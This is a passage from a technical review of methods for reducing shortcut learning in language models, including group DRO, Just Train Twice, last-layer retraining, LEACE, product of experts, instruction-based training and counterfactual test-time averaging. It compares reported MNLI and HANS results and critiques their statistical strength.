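where *n*_*g* is the number of examples in the group. This isn't enough for a large network, which can memorise the training examples of every group and bring all the losses close to zero. It can then still fail on new examples from a small group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore combined group DRO with strong weight decay or early stopping. This raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on an NLI task and two image tasks.

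*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) notes that group DRO can overfit small groups. Such overfitting would be a serious problem for word overlap in MNLI, where the group of non-entailed pairs with full overlap has only 261 examples.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids labelling the training examples. It trains a first model briefly, collects the examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats each of them several times. The idea is that a briefly trained model has learned the shortcut but not yet the exceptions.

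One test on MNLI used six groups, defined by the label and whether the hypothesis contains a negation. Worst-group accuracy was 67.9% with standard training, 72.6% with Just Train Twice and 77.7% with group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 82.4% with standard training to 78.6% with Just Train Twice and 81.4% with group DRO.

The first model's errors did not identify the shortcut well. They included 67% of the neutral pairs with a negation, the worst group, but these pairs made up only 2.2% of the errors, compared with 1.0% of the training data. Nearly 98% of the repeated examples therefore came from other groups.

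### Refitting the last layer or erasing a direction

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), freezes a trained network except for its last layer, which is replaced and trained on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. The method assumes that standard training has already taught the network the features it needs and that the original last layer gives too much weight to the shortcut. The new layer is a logistic regression on the network's final features (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023), so it can't recover information missing from them. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024), argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They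 improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by using features from all layers.

LEACE changes the representations so that no linear classifier can predict the cue from them better than a constant guess would. For a cue that is either present or absent, this requires the average representation to be the same in both cases. Suppose one number in the representation averages 3 with the cue and 1 without it, and half the examples have the cue. Subtracting 1 where the cue is present and adding 1 where it is absent brings both averages to 2. This simple version requires a cue label for each new example, while the standard version in *LEACE* (2023) uses cue labels only for fitting. The standard version changes the representations less than any other linear correction that removes the cue in this sense.

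If the cue is correlated with the label, erasing it can also remove evidence for the label. High word overlap often accompanies entailment, so the direction that separates high from low overlap probably carries some information about entailment. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label.

### A comparison on MNLI and HANS

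*UNMASK* compares most of these methods, but not confidence regularisation or group DRO, using the surface patterns that its edits confirmed. The patterns serve as input to the bias model and define the groups, so nobody had to label examples by hand. The comparison also includes a weighted product of experts that balances each pattern across the labels, and SCER, which penalises a cue's direction in the representation and targets the worst group.

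The DFR row below is for a version of DFR that fine-tunes the whole network, not just the last layer, on the balanced groups. The table gives accuracy in per cent over three seeds, with standard deviations for the total. The last column is calculated from the others, which is possible because the two halves of HANS are the same size.

| Model | Training | HANS, total | Non-entailment: lexical | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | Entailment half |
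|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard fine-tuning | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 99 |
| BERT | DFR, whole network | 56.8 ± 3.5 | 27.2 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 97 |
| BERT | LEACE | 57.3 ± 4.2 | 50.2 | 35.8 | 34.3 | 75 |
| BERT | Just Train Twice | 58.2 ± 2.1 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 34.0 | 85 |
| BERT | SCER | 59.6 ± 2.9 | 36.0 | 6.7 | 21.2 | 98 |
| BERT | Product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 95 |
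| BERT | Weighted product of experts | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 93 |
| RoBERTa | Standard fine-tuning | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 98 |
| RoBERTa | DFR, whole network | 76.7 ± 0.7 | 86.3 | 34.4 | 47.1 | 98 |
| RoBERTa | LEACE | 71.6 ± 5.4 | 94.9 | 59.3 | 63.1 | 71 |
| RoBERTa | Just Train Twice | 72.5 ± 0.3 | 74.3 | 37.3 | 40.2 | 94 |
| RoBERTa | SCER | 75.3 ± 1.2 | 81.8 | 27.8 | 46.0 | 99 |
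| RoBERTa | Product of experts | 78.0 ± 1.1 | 88.4 | 36.4 | 52.0 | 97 |
| RoBERTa | Weighted product of experts | 78.6 ± 0.6 | 90.2 | 39.8 | 55.2 | 95 |

LEACE has some of the highest non-entailment scores, but much of the gain comes from answering "non-entailment" more often. Its reported entailment accuracy, 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, is even lower than the calculated values. *UNMASK* states that every other method stayed above 97% on entailment, but this doesn't fit the paper's own totals. BERT with Just Train Twice averages 31% on the non-entailment cells, so a total of 58.2% requires about 85% on the entailment half. Some of that method's gain therefore also seems to come from answering "non-entailment" more often.

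On MNLI, BERT scored 84.6% with standard fine-tuning, 83.7% with product of experts and 83.6% with SCER. The weighted product lost at most 1.2 points, while LEACE lost about 15. RoBERTa scored 87.3% with product of experts.

Refitting only the last layer with DFR worked badly on BERT. In its original form, MNLI accuracy was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% with the three seeds, and HANS accuracy averaged 51.3%. A more stable version still lost 3.4 points on MNLI. On RoBERTa, the original form was harmless but hardly helped, with 87.4% on MNLI and 75.1% on HANS.

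The order reversed on CivilComments, where the cues are mostly mentions of social groups. Refitting BERT's last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 66.0% for product of experts. This is probably because a group mention is a simple feature that the last layer can reweight, whereas judging a HANS pair requires comparing the structure of two sentences.

### Which gains exceed the variation between seeds?

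Fine-tuning the whole network with DFR raised BERT's total HANS score by 4.4 points. With three seeds per method, an unpaired *t*-test that allows for unequal variances gives

*t* = (56.84 − 52.41) / √((3.54² + 1.65²)/3) = 4.43 / 2.25 ≈ 2.0,

with about 3 degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold is then about 3.2, so a gain would have to exceed seven points to count as significant. The result is compatible with no effect at all on the total score.

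Accuracy on the constituent cell varies much less between seeds than the total does, and its rise from 5.3 ± 0.9% to 15.7 ± 1.7% gives a *t* of about 9. DFR did change BERT's predictions on these pairs, even if the total is too noisy to show it. However, some of the change could be a shift towards predicting "non-entailment", and BERT still got 84% of these pairs wrong.

Product of experts passes the test on the total score for both models, with *t* ≈ 4.5 for BERT and 3.3 for RoBERTa. But because six methods were tested, a few results at the 5% level are weaker evidence than they would be for a single planned comparison. The weighted version's 1.2-point advantage on BERT could easily be due to chance (*t* ≈ 0.3). With ordinary product of experts, BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap cell was 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4% for the three seeds, so a single run would be very weak evidence about this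 method.

*UNMASK* also measured how much the debiased BERT models still responded when an edit removed one of the confirmed patterns. Fine-tuning the whole network with DFR cut the response by 62%, and product of experts cut it by 52 ± 23%, but product of experts gained more than twice as much on HANS as DFR did. A smaller response to the patterns evidently doesn't mean that a model judges the sentences correctly.

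### Can training remove an unknown shortcut?

If the shortcut and the intended rule agree on every training example, no weighting of those examples can separate them. He et al. showed this by inserting into SNLI hypotheses a word that revealed the label. When the word did so in every training example, accuracy fell to chance under both standard training and product of experts on a test set where the word was random. In that case, the developer needs other information, such as new examples.

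Real datasets usually contain exceptions to a shortcut, and a method can look for them without a description of the shortcut. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses product of experts with a generally weak model as the bias model, which learns the shortcuts during training. Like Just Train Twice, this assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task. An example can also be difficult because it is mislabelled or requires unusual knowledge, and these methods will give it more weight too.

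Some gains on HANS don't require knowledge of word overlap. When *UNMASK* built the bias model from the ten most predictive single words, BERT scored 60.5% on HANS with one seed, so most of the gain from product of experts remained. On lexical overlap, the word-based version scored 40.1%, while the full set of patterns scored 50.9% with the same seed. Knowing the shortcut seems to help, but one seed is too few to say how much. The hypothesis-only bias model of He and colleagues and the unflattened targets of Utama and colleagues also improved HANS scores without measuring overlap. All three results could partly reflect a general benefit of learning less from easy examples, or of training for longer.

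Choosing a method's settings can also depend on knowing the shortcut. Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they tuned it by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on a set of bird photographs and from 81.1% to 40.6% on a set of celebrity faces. Standard training, tuned with the group labels, scored 72.6% and 47.2%. The labelled set can be small (119 validation photographs were enough for the birds), but someone still has to know which groups to label.

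## Larger models and corrections at test time

BERT and RoBERTa, the models in most of the experiments so far, have a few hundred million weights at most. Large generative models have billions, and people often describe the task in a prompt instead of fine-tuning them. In the tests below, many of these models still follow shortcuts, but how strongly depends on the prompt and the training data as well as size.

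### Prompted models in 2023

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight models with the Shortcut Suite. They gave each model the task alone, with three MNLI examples, or with an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy in per cent for seven of the models, averaged over the suite's three HANS sets.

| Model | No examples: entailment | No examples: non-entailment | Three examples: entailment | Three examples: non-entailment | Step by step: entailment | Step by step: non-entailment |
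|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96 | 85 | 94 | 88 | 96 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65 | 61 | 94 | 24 | 73 | 57 |
| Gemini-Pro | 83 | 65 | 95 | 53 | 70 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 | 82 | 77 | 63 | 77 | 72 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 70 | 37 | 59 | 56 | 66 | 41 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 98 | 16 | 92 | 24 | 55 | 58 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 69 | 43 | 100 | 3 | 72 | 47 |

GPT-4 did far better than a fine-tuned BERT, even though the researchers hadn't trained GPT-4 on NLI. It did worst on subsequences, where it got 73.5% of the non-entailments right when given no examples. Some of these scores may be inflated by test pairs in the pretraining data.

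Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts unless they reason step by step. The Llama 2 results support this only weakly. With three examples in the prompt, accuracy on the non-entailment half of the test falls steadily with model size, from 56% to 3%, but without examples it doesn't. Averaged over the entailment and non-entailment halves, all three sizes score between 51% and 59% with every prompt, so they differ mainly in how often they answer "entailment".

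The same problem affects one of the paper's examples of how step-by-step reasoning helps. On the constituent pairs, the reasoning raised the 13B model's non-entailment accuracy from 0.8% to 41.7%, but entailment accuracy fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so the average of the two hardly changed. GPT-4's improvement on the same set, from 80% to 94%, is more convincing because its entailment accuracy stayed at about 96%.

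Negation was harder for GPT-4 than word overlap. Adding a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the end of MNLI hypotheses lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. It also answered "contradiction" more often, as a model that relies on negation words would. But one of the six phrases was "and history never change", which isn't a logical truth, so "neutral" would be a defensible answer there.

On paraphrase detection, GPT-4 scored 73.7% on ordinary Quora pairs and 64.2% on PAWS, and Gemini-Pro scored 75.9% and 47.4%. The models labeled more pairs as duplicates on PAWS than on the ordinary pairs, which again fits reliance on word overlap.

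All these models are several generations old, but their scores are still a useful warning about method, since adding a few examples to the prompt could change the result as much as switching models.

### Prompting and fine-tuning at the same size

Earlier studies had found that prompted models do better on OOD sets than fine-tuned ones, but they typically compared a very large prompted model, such as GPT-3, with a small fine-tuned one. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, used the same models for both methods. They gave seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, 16 labelled examples each, either in the prompt or as training data. They repeated this with ten sets of examples and tested the models on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

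The examples came from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller NLI dataset. When checkpoints were chosen by in-distribution accuracy, fine-tuning beat prompting on HANS by 8 to 12 points for the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. For the next two smaller models, the difference was one to three points. For the largest model, the methods were tied with MNLI examples, and prompting was two points ahead with RTE examples.

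The same experiment shows how the earlier comparisons could be misleading. Prompting the 30-billion-parameter model beat fine-tuning the 350-million-parameter one by 7 to 9 points, but most of that advantage came from the difference in model size.

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does better than prompting for the largest model too. Their conclusion depends on choosing the checkpoint by its HANS accuracy, which gives fine-tuning an advantage because prompting produces no checkpoints to choose from. But the choice doesn't require much data. In one test, accuracy on 50 random out-of-distribution examples correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full set during training.

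The effect of additional training data also depended on model size. The smallest models improved in distribution but still did poorly on HANS, like the RoBERTa-large model that Utama and colleagues fine-tuned on a few hundred examples. The larger OPT models improved on both. However, the results varied a lot between sets of examples, and the paraphrase experiment was uninformative because few models learned the task from 16 Quora pairs.

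### Instruction tuning and narrow fine-tuning

OPT models have no instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Nearly all the models that people prompt today have it, but it doesn't prevent shortcuts. Matton and colleagues asked six instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to judge solutions to maths problems. They added the sentence "I think this solution is incorrect" to 95% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. Without any further fine-tuning, the models were right 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The test included no versions of the models without instruction tuning, so it can't show whether they learned to defer to the stated opinion during pretraining or instruction tuning.

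Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can leave a modern model with the same heuristics as older models. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples. Llama scored 92.0% on MNLI's matched set, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. On HANS, it got 99.9% of the entailments right but 39.2% of the non-entailments. Qwen's figures were similar, at 99.2% and 45.1%.

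That is much better than BERT but no better than RoBERTa, which averaged about 50% on the non-entailment cells in *UNMASK* after training on the full MNLI set. The comparison is uneven because 1,000 examples contain hardly any pairs that contradict the heuristic. It also lacks scores for Llama and Qwen before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the bias fine-tuning caused.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

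The best current models make few mistakes on easy questions, but the usual accuracy figure doesn't show how unevenly those mistakes are spread. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and each family tests the same skill with different names, wording or images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total, averaged 85.8%.

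To estimate this chance, the researchers sampled six answers per question. If *c* of them are right, the chance that four chosen at random are all right is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. A model with five right answers has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its chance of getting all four right is only 5/15, or 33%. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions.

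If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions.

The exam doesn't test for shortcuts. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But a shortcut test can use the same kind of scoring, as the consistency measure for contrast sets does. If each HANS-like example labeled "entailment" had a partner with the same words and the opposite label, a model that always answered "entailment" would never get both examples right.

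### Stating the intended rule during training

A developer who can describe a shortcut in a sentence might add a warning to each training example. Gao and colleagues found that such a warning made little difference on HANS. Their method, Contrastive Prior Steering (CPS), uses two instructions. For NLI, the positive instruction tells the model to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to predict entailment just because the words match, while the negative one tells it to use "shallow lexical heuristics".

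The model processes each training example without an instruction, with the positive one and with the negative one. If the losses for the correct label are *L*₀, *L*₊ and *L*₋, training minimises

*L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋).

The minus sign rewards the model for giving the correct label a low probability under the negative instruction. At test time, the model receives neither instruction. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

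| Model | Training | MNLI, matched | HANS, total | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 92.0 | 69.6 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Positive instruction only | 91.7 | 70.6 | 98.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CPS | 91.5 | 73.1 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Standard | 92.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Positive instruction only | 92.8 | 71.5 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
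| Qwen 2.5 7B | CPS | 92.9 | 74.7 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

CPS raised non-entailment accuracy by 8.3 and 5.2 points in the two models while barely lowering accuracy elsewhere. The researchers used three seeds but did not report the spread for HANS. If the standard deviation were 4 points, as for BERT's constituent pairs, neither gain would pass the nine-point threshold for three seeds, although the improvement in both models is some evidence of a real effect. Part of the gain could also come from a shift in the cutoff between the labels, since models with standard training got nearly every entailment right and could lose a little accuracy there.

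The comparison also lacks a control that Gao and colleagues used on other tasks, in which the model learns the correct label under all three versions of the input. On a set of online comments, Llama's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic comments) was 0.761 with standard training, 0.833 with this control and 0.864 with CPS. The control, which doesn't use the minus sign, therefore achieved most of the gain seen with CPS. It is unknown how much of the gain on HANS could be achieved the same way.

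It is also unclear why the minus sign helps. For an entailed pair with full word overlap, shallow heuristics give the correct answer, yet the loss falls when the model gives that answer a lower probability under the negative instruction. With γ = 0.1 and λ = 1, lowering that probability from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the loss by 0.23, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches zero. Gao and colleagues control this effect with a small γ and a cap on the size of each update.

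The strongest results come from artificial data. In 200 training examples, the answer was both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2, so the data could not show which rule was intended. When the instructions favoured the first number, CPS followed the intended rule on 96.3% of test examples that separated the two rules, compared with 65.3% for standard training. When they favoured the second number, the figures were 100% and 34.7%. Instructions can therefore supply information missing from the examples, but whoever writes them has to know what to include. The NLI instructions, for example, name all three HANS heuristics.

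### Comparing each example's gradient with a trusted set

In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) don't describe the shortcut. They rely on a validation set in which the intended rule always gives the label. For each training example, the method computes the cosine similarity *A* between its gradient and the average validation gradient. It also computes *R*, the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning before it. The example's shortcut score is

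*S* = max(0, 0.3 − *A*) + max(0, *R* − 0.5),

and its weight in training is e^(−3*S*). An example with *A* = −0.1 and *R* = 0.6 has a score of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and a weight of about 0.22.

The method then changes the gradients. If *A* is below 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. Removing this part makes sense when *A* is negative, because it would worsen validation performance, but when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, the part removed would have helped. If *R* is above 0.5, the method also halves the part of the gradient that comes from the answer.

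The experiments used a transformer with 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. One task was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. The shortcut determined 70% of the training labels. Where the shortcut was wrong, accuracy averaged 19.4% with standard training, 54.6% with the best alternative on this measure and 87.9% with the full method. Reweighting alone reached 40.1%, and changing the gradients alone reached 40.5%.

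These gains are large, but the method used 500 validation examples that followed the true rule, and the paper doesn't compare it with training directly on those examples. The paper's search over settings also lists 74.2% for what appear to be the same settings that produced the 87.9% result, so results may vary considerably between runs. The experiments provide no evidence about large models, despite the paper's title. Even at this size, computing a separate gradient for every example made training take about 2.5 times as much compute.

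### Instructions to ignore a cue

Another approach trains the model to follow instructions about which cues to use or ignore, so that a user can choose at test time. *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) presents this method as focus instruction tuning. Each training input comes with an instruction to focus on a feature or ignore it, and the target label depends on the instruction. Suppose the fiction genre is correlated with the label "entailment". For a fictional pair whose true label is "contradiction", the target is "entailment" when the instruction is to focus on genre and "contradiction" when it is to ignore genre. Training is otherwise ordinary fine-tuning on these targets.

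The test used part of MNLI and three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. When told to ignore genre, the models scored over 80% even on three genres absent from training. But genre and label were independent in the training data, so there was no genre shortcut for the models to learn. The experiment therefore shows that the models can follow such instructions, but not that the instructions can undo a shortcut learned from biased data. Genre is also much easier to separate from meaning than word overlap is.

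### Averaging over edits of a known cue

Counterfactual test-time augmentation leaves the model unchanged. Matton and colleagues take each test input, use an editor to make one version for every value of the cue, and average the model's predictions:

*f*(*x*) = Σₛ *wₛ* × *M*(*x* edited to have cue value *s*),

where *M* is the model's probability for a label and the weights *wₛ* add up to 1. With fixed weights and perfect edits, the original value of the cue no longer affects the result.

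One of their tasks is to decide from a short biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal. Suppose that 95% of paralegals and 5% of attorneys in the training data are women, and the two jobs are equally common. Presenting someone as a woman then multiplies the model's odds for "paralegal" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and presenting them as a man divides the odds by 19. The table shows the result for two biographies. The second column is the probability of "paralegal" given everything except gender.

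| Biography | Without gender | Edited to a woman | Edited to a man | Equal average | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

If A is a man and B is a woman, the unaided model gives A 0.11 and B 0.93, which is the wrong order. The equal average restores the order but pulls both probabilities towards a half. The best weights recover the correct probabilities. For A, the weight for the version with a woman is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68, and

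0.68 × 0.978 + 0.32 × 0.109 ≈ 0.70.

In practice, nobody knows the 0.70 in advance. Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This worked well when they had fine-tuned the model on the input text as well as the labels, but often worked badly otherwise, so they also provide a procedure that checks the estimated weights on unlabelled data and uses equal weights if a check fails.

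The next table covers models fine-tuned on the labels alone, for which the procedure always chose equal weights. Each figure is an AUROC, the chance that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other, averaged over six models. Guessing gives 0.5. The training data tied the cue to the label at 95% strength, and the reversed test reverses that association.

| Task and test | Original input | Equal average | Retrained on balanced data |
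|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, cue reversed | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Maths, cue as in training | 0.964 | 0.676 | 0.786 |
| Occupation, cue reversed | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, cue as in training | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.956 |

For occupations, averaging did as well as retraining when the cue was reversed. For maths, it removed the influence of the user's opinion, but the model still judged solutions with only 52% accuracy. The model may have learned little mathematics because the opinion was so informative in its training data. With a cue strength of 75%, averaging reached 0.796, about the same as retraining. However, the occupation results don't follow this pattern, and each setting had only one training run.

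Averaging lowers performance where the cue still works (second and fourth rows), as does retraining on balanced data. Without fine-tuning, averaging raised the score on the reversed maths test from 0.113 to 0.609. It raised the occupations score only from 0.762 to 0.792, because the models relied less on gender to begin with.

The method needs a known cue with a known list of values, and an editor that changes only the cue. For maths, a simple program could swap the opinion sentence. For biographies, Claude Opus rewrote the names, pronouns and titles, Claude Sonnet checked the result, and a program ran five further checks. The test included only those paralegal biographies that the editor could present as either gender, so it probably makes editing look easier than it would be on unselected texts.

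Retraining requires labelled, balanced data and access to the model's weights. In these experiments, it took six passes through 2,000 to 3,500 examples on one GPU, and each prediction afterwards took the same amount of computation as before. Averaging needs no labelled data or training, and if both predictions count equally, it needs only the model's probability for each label. But every biography requires two predictions, an edit by a larger model and a check of that edit. A million biographies would require two million predictions and at least a million edits, so retraining is probably cheaper for a developer who has the data and expects heavy use. Averaging suits people who use someone else's model or have few texts to classify.

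Matton and colleagues did not test the method on HANS or PAWS, and word overlap would be a difficult cue for it. To lower the overlap between "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", an editor would have to reword one sentence without changing who paid whom. An editor that could do this reliably could probably also tell whether the first sentence entails the second.
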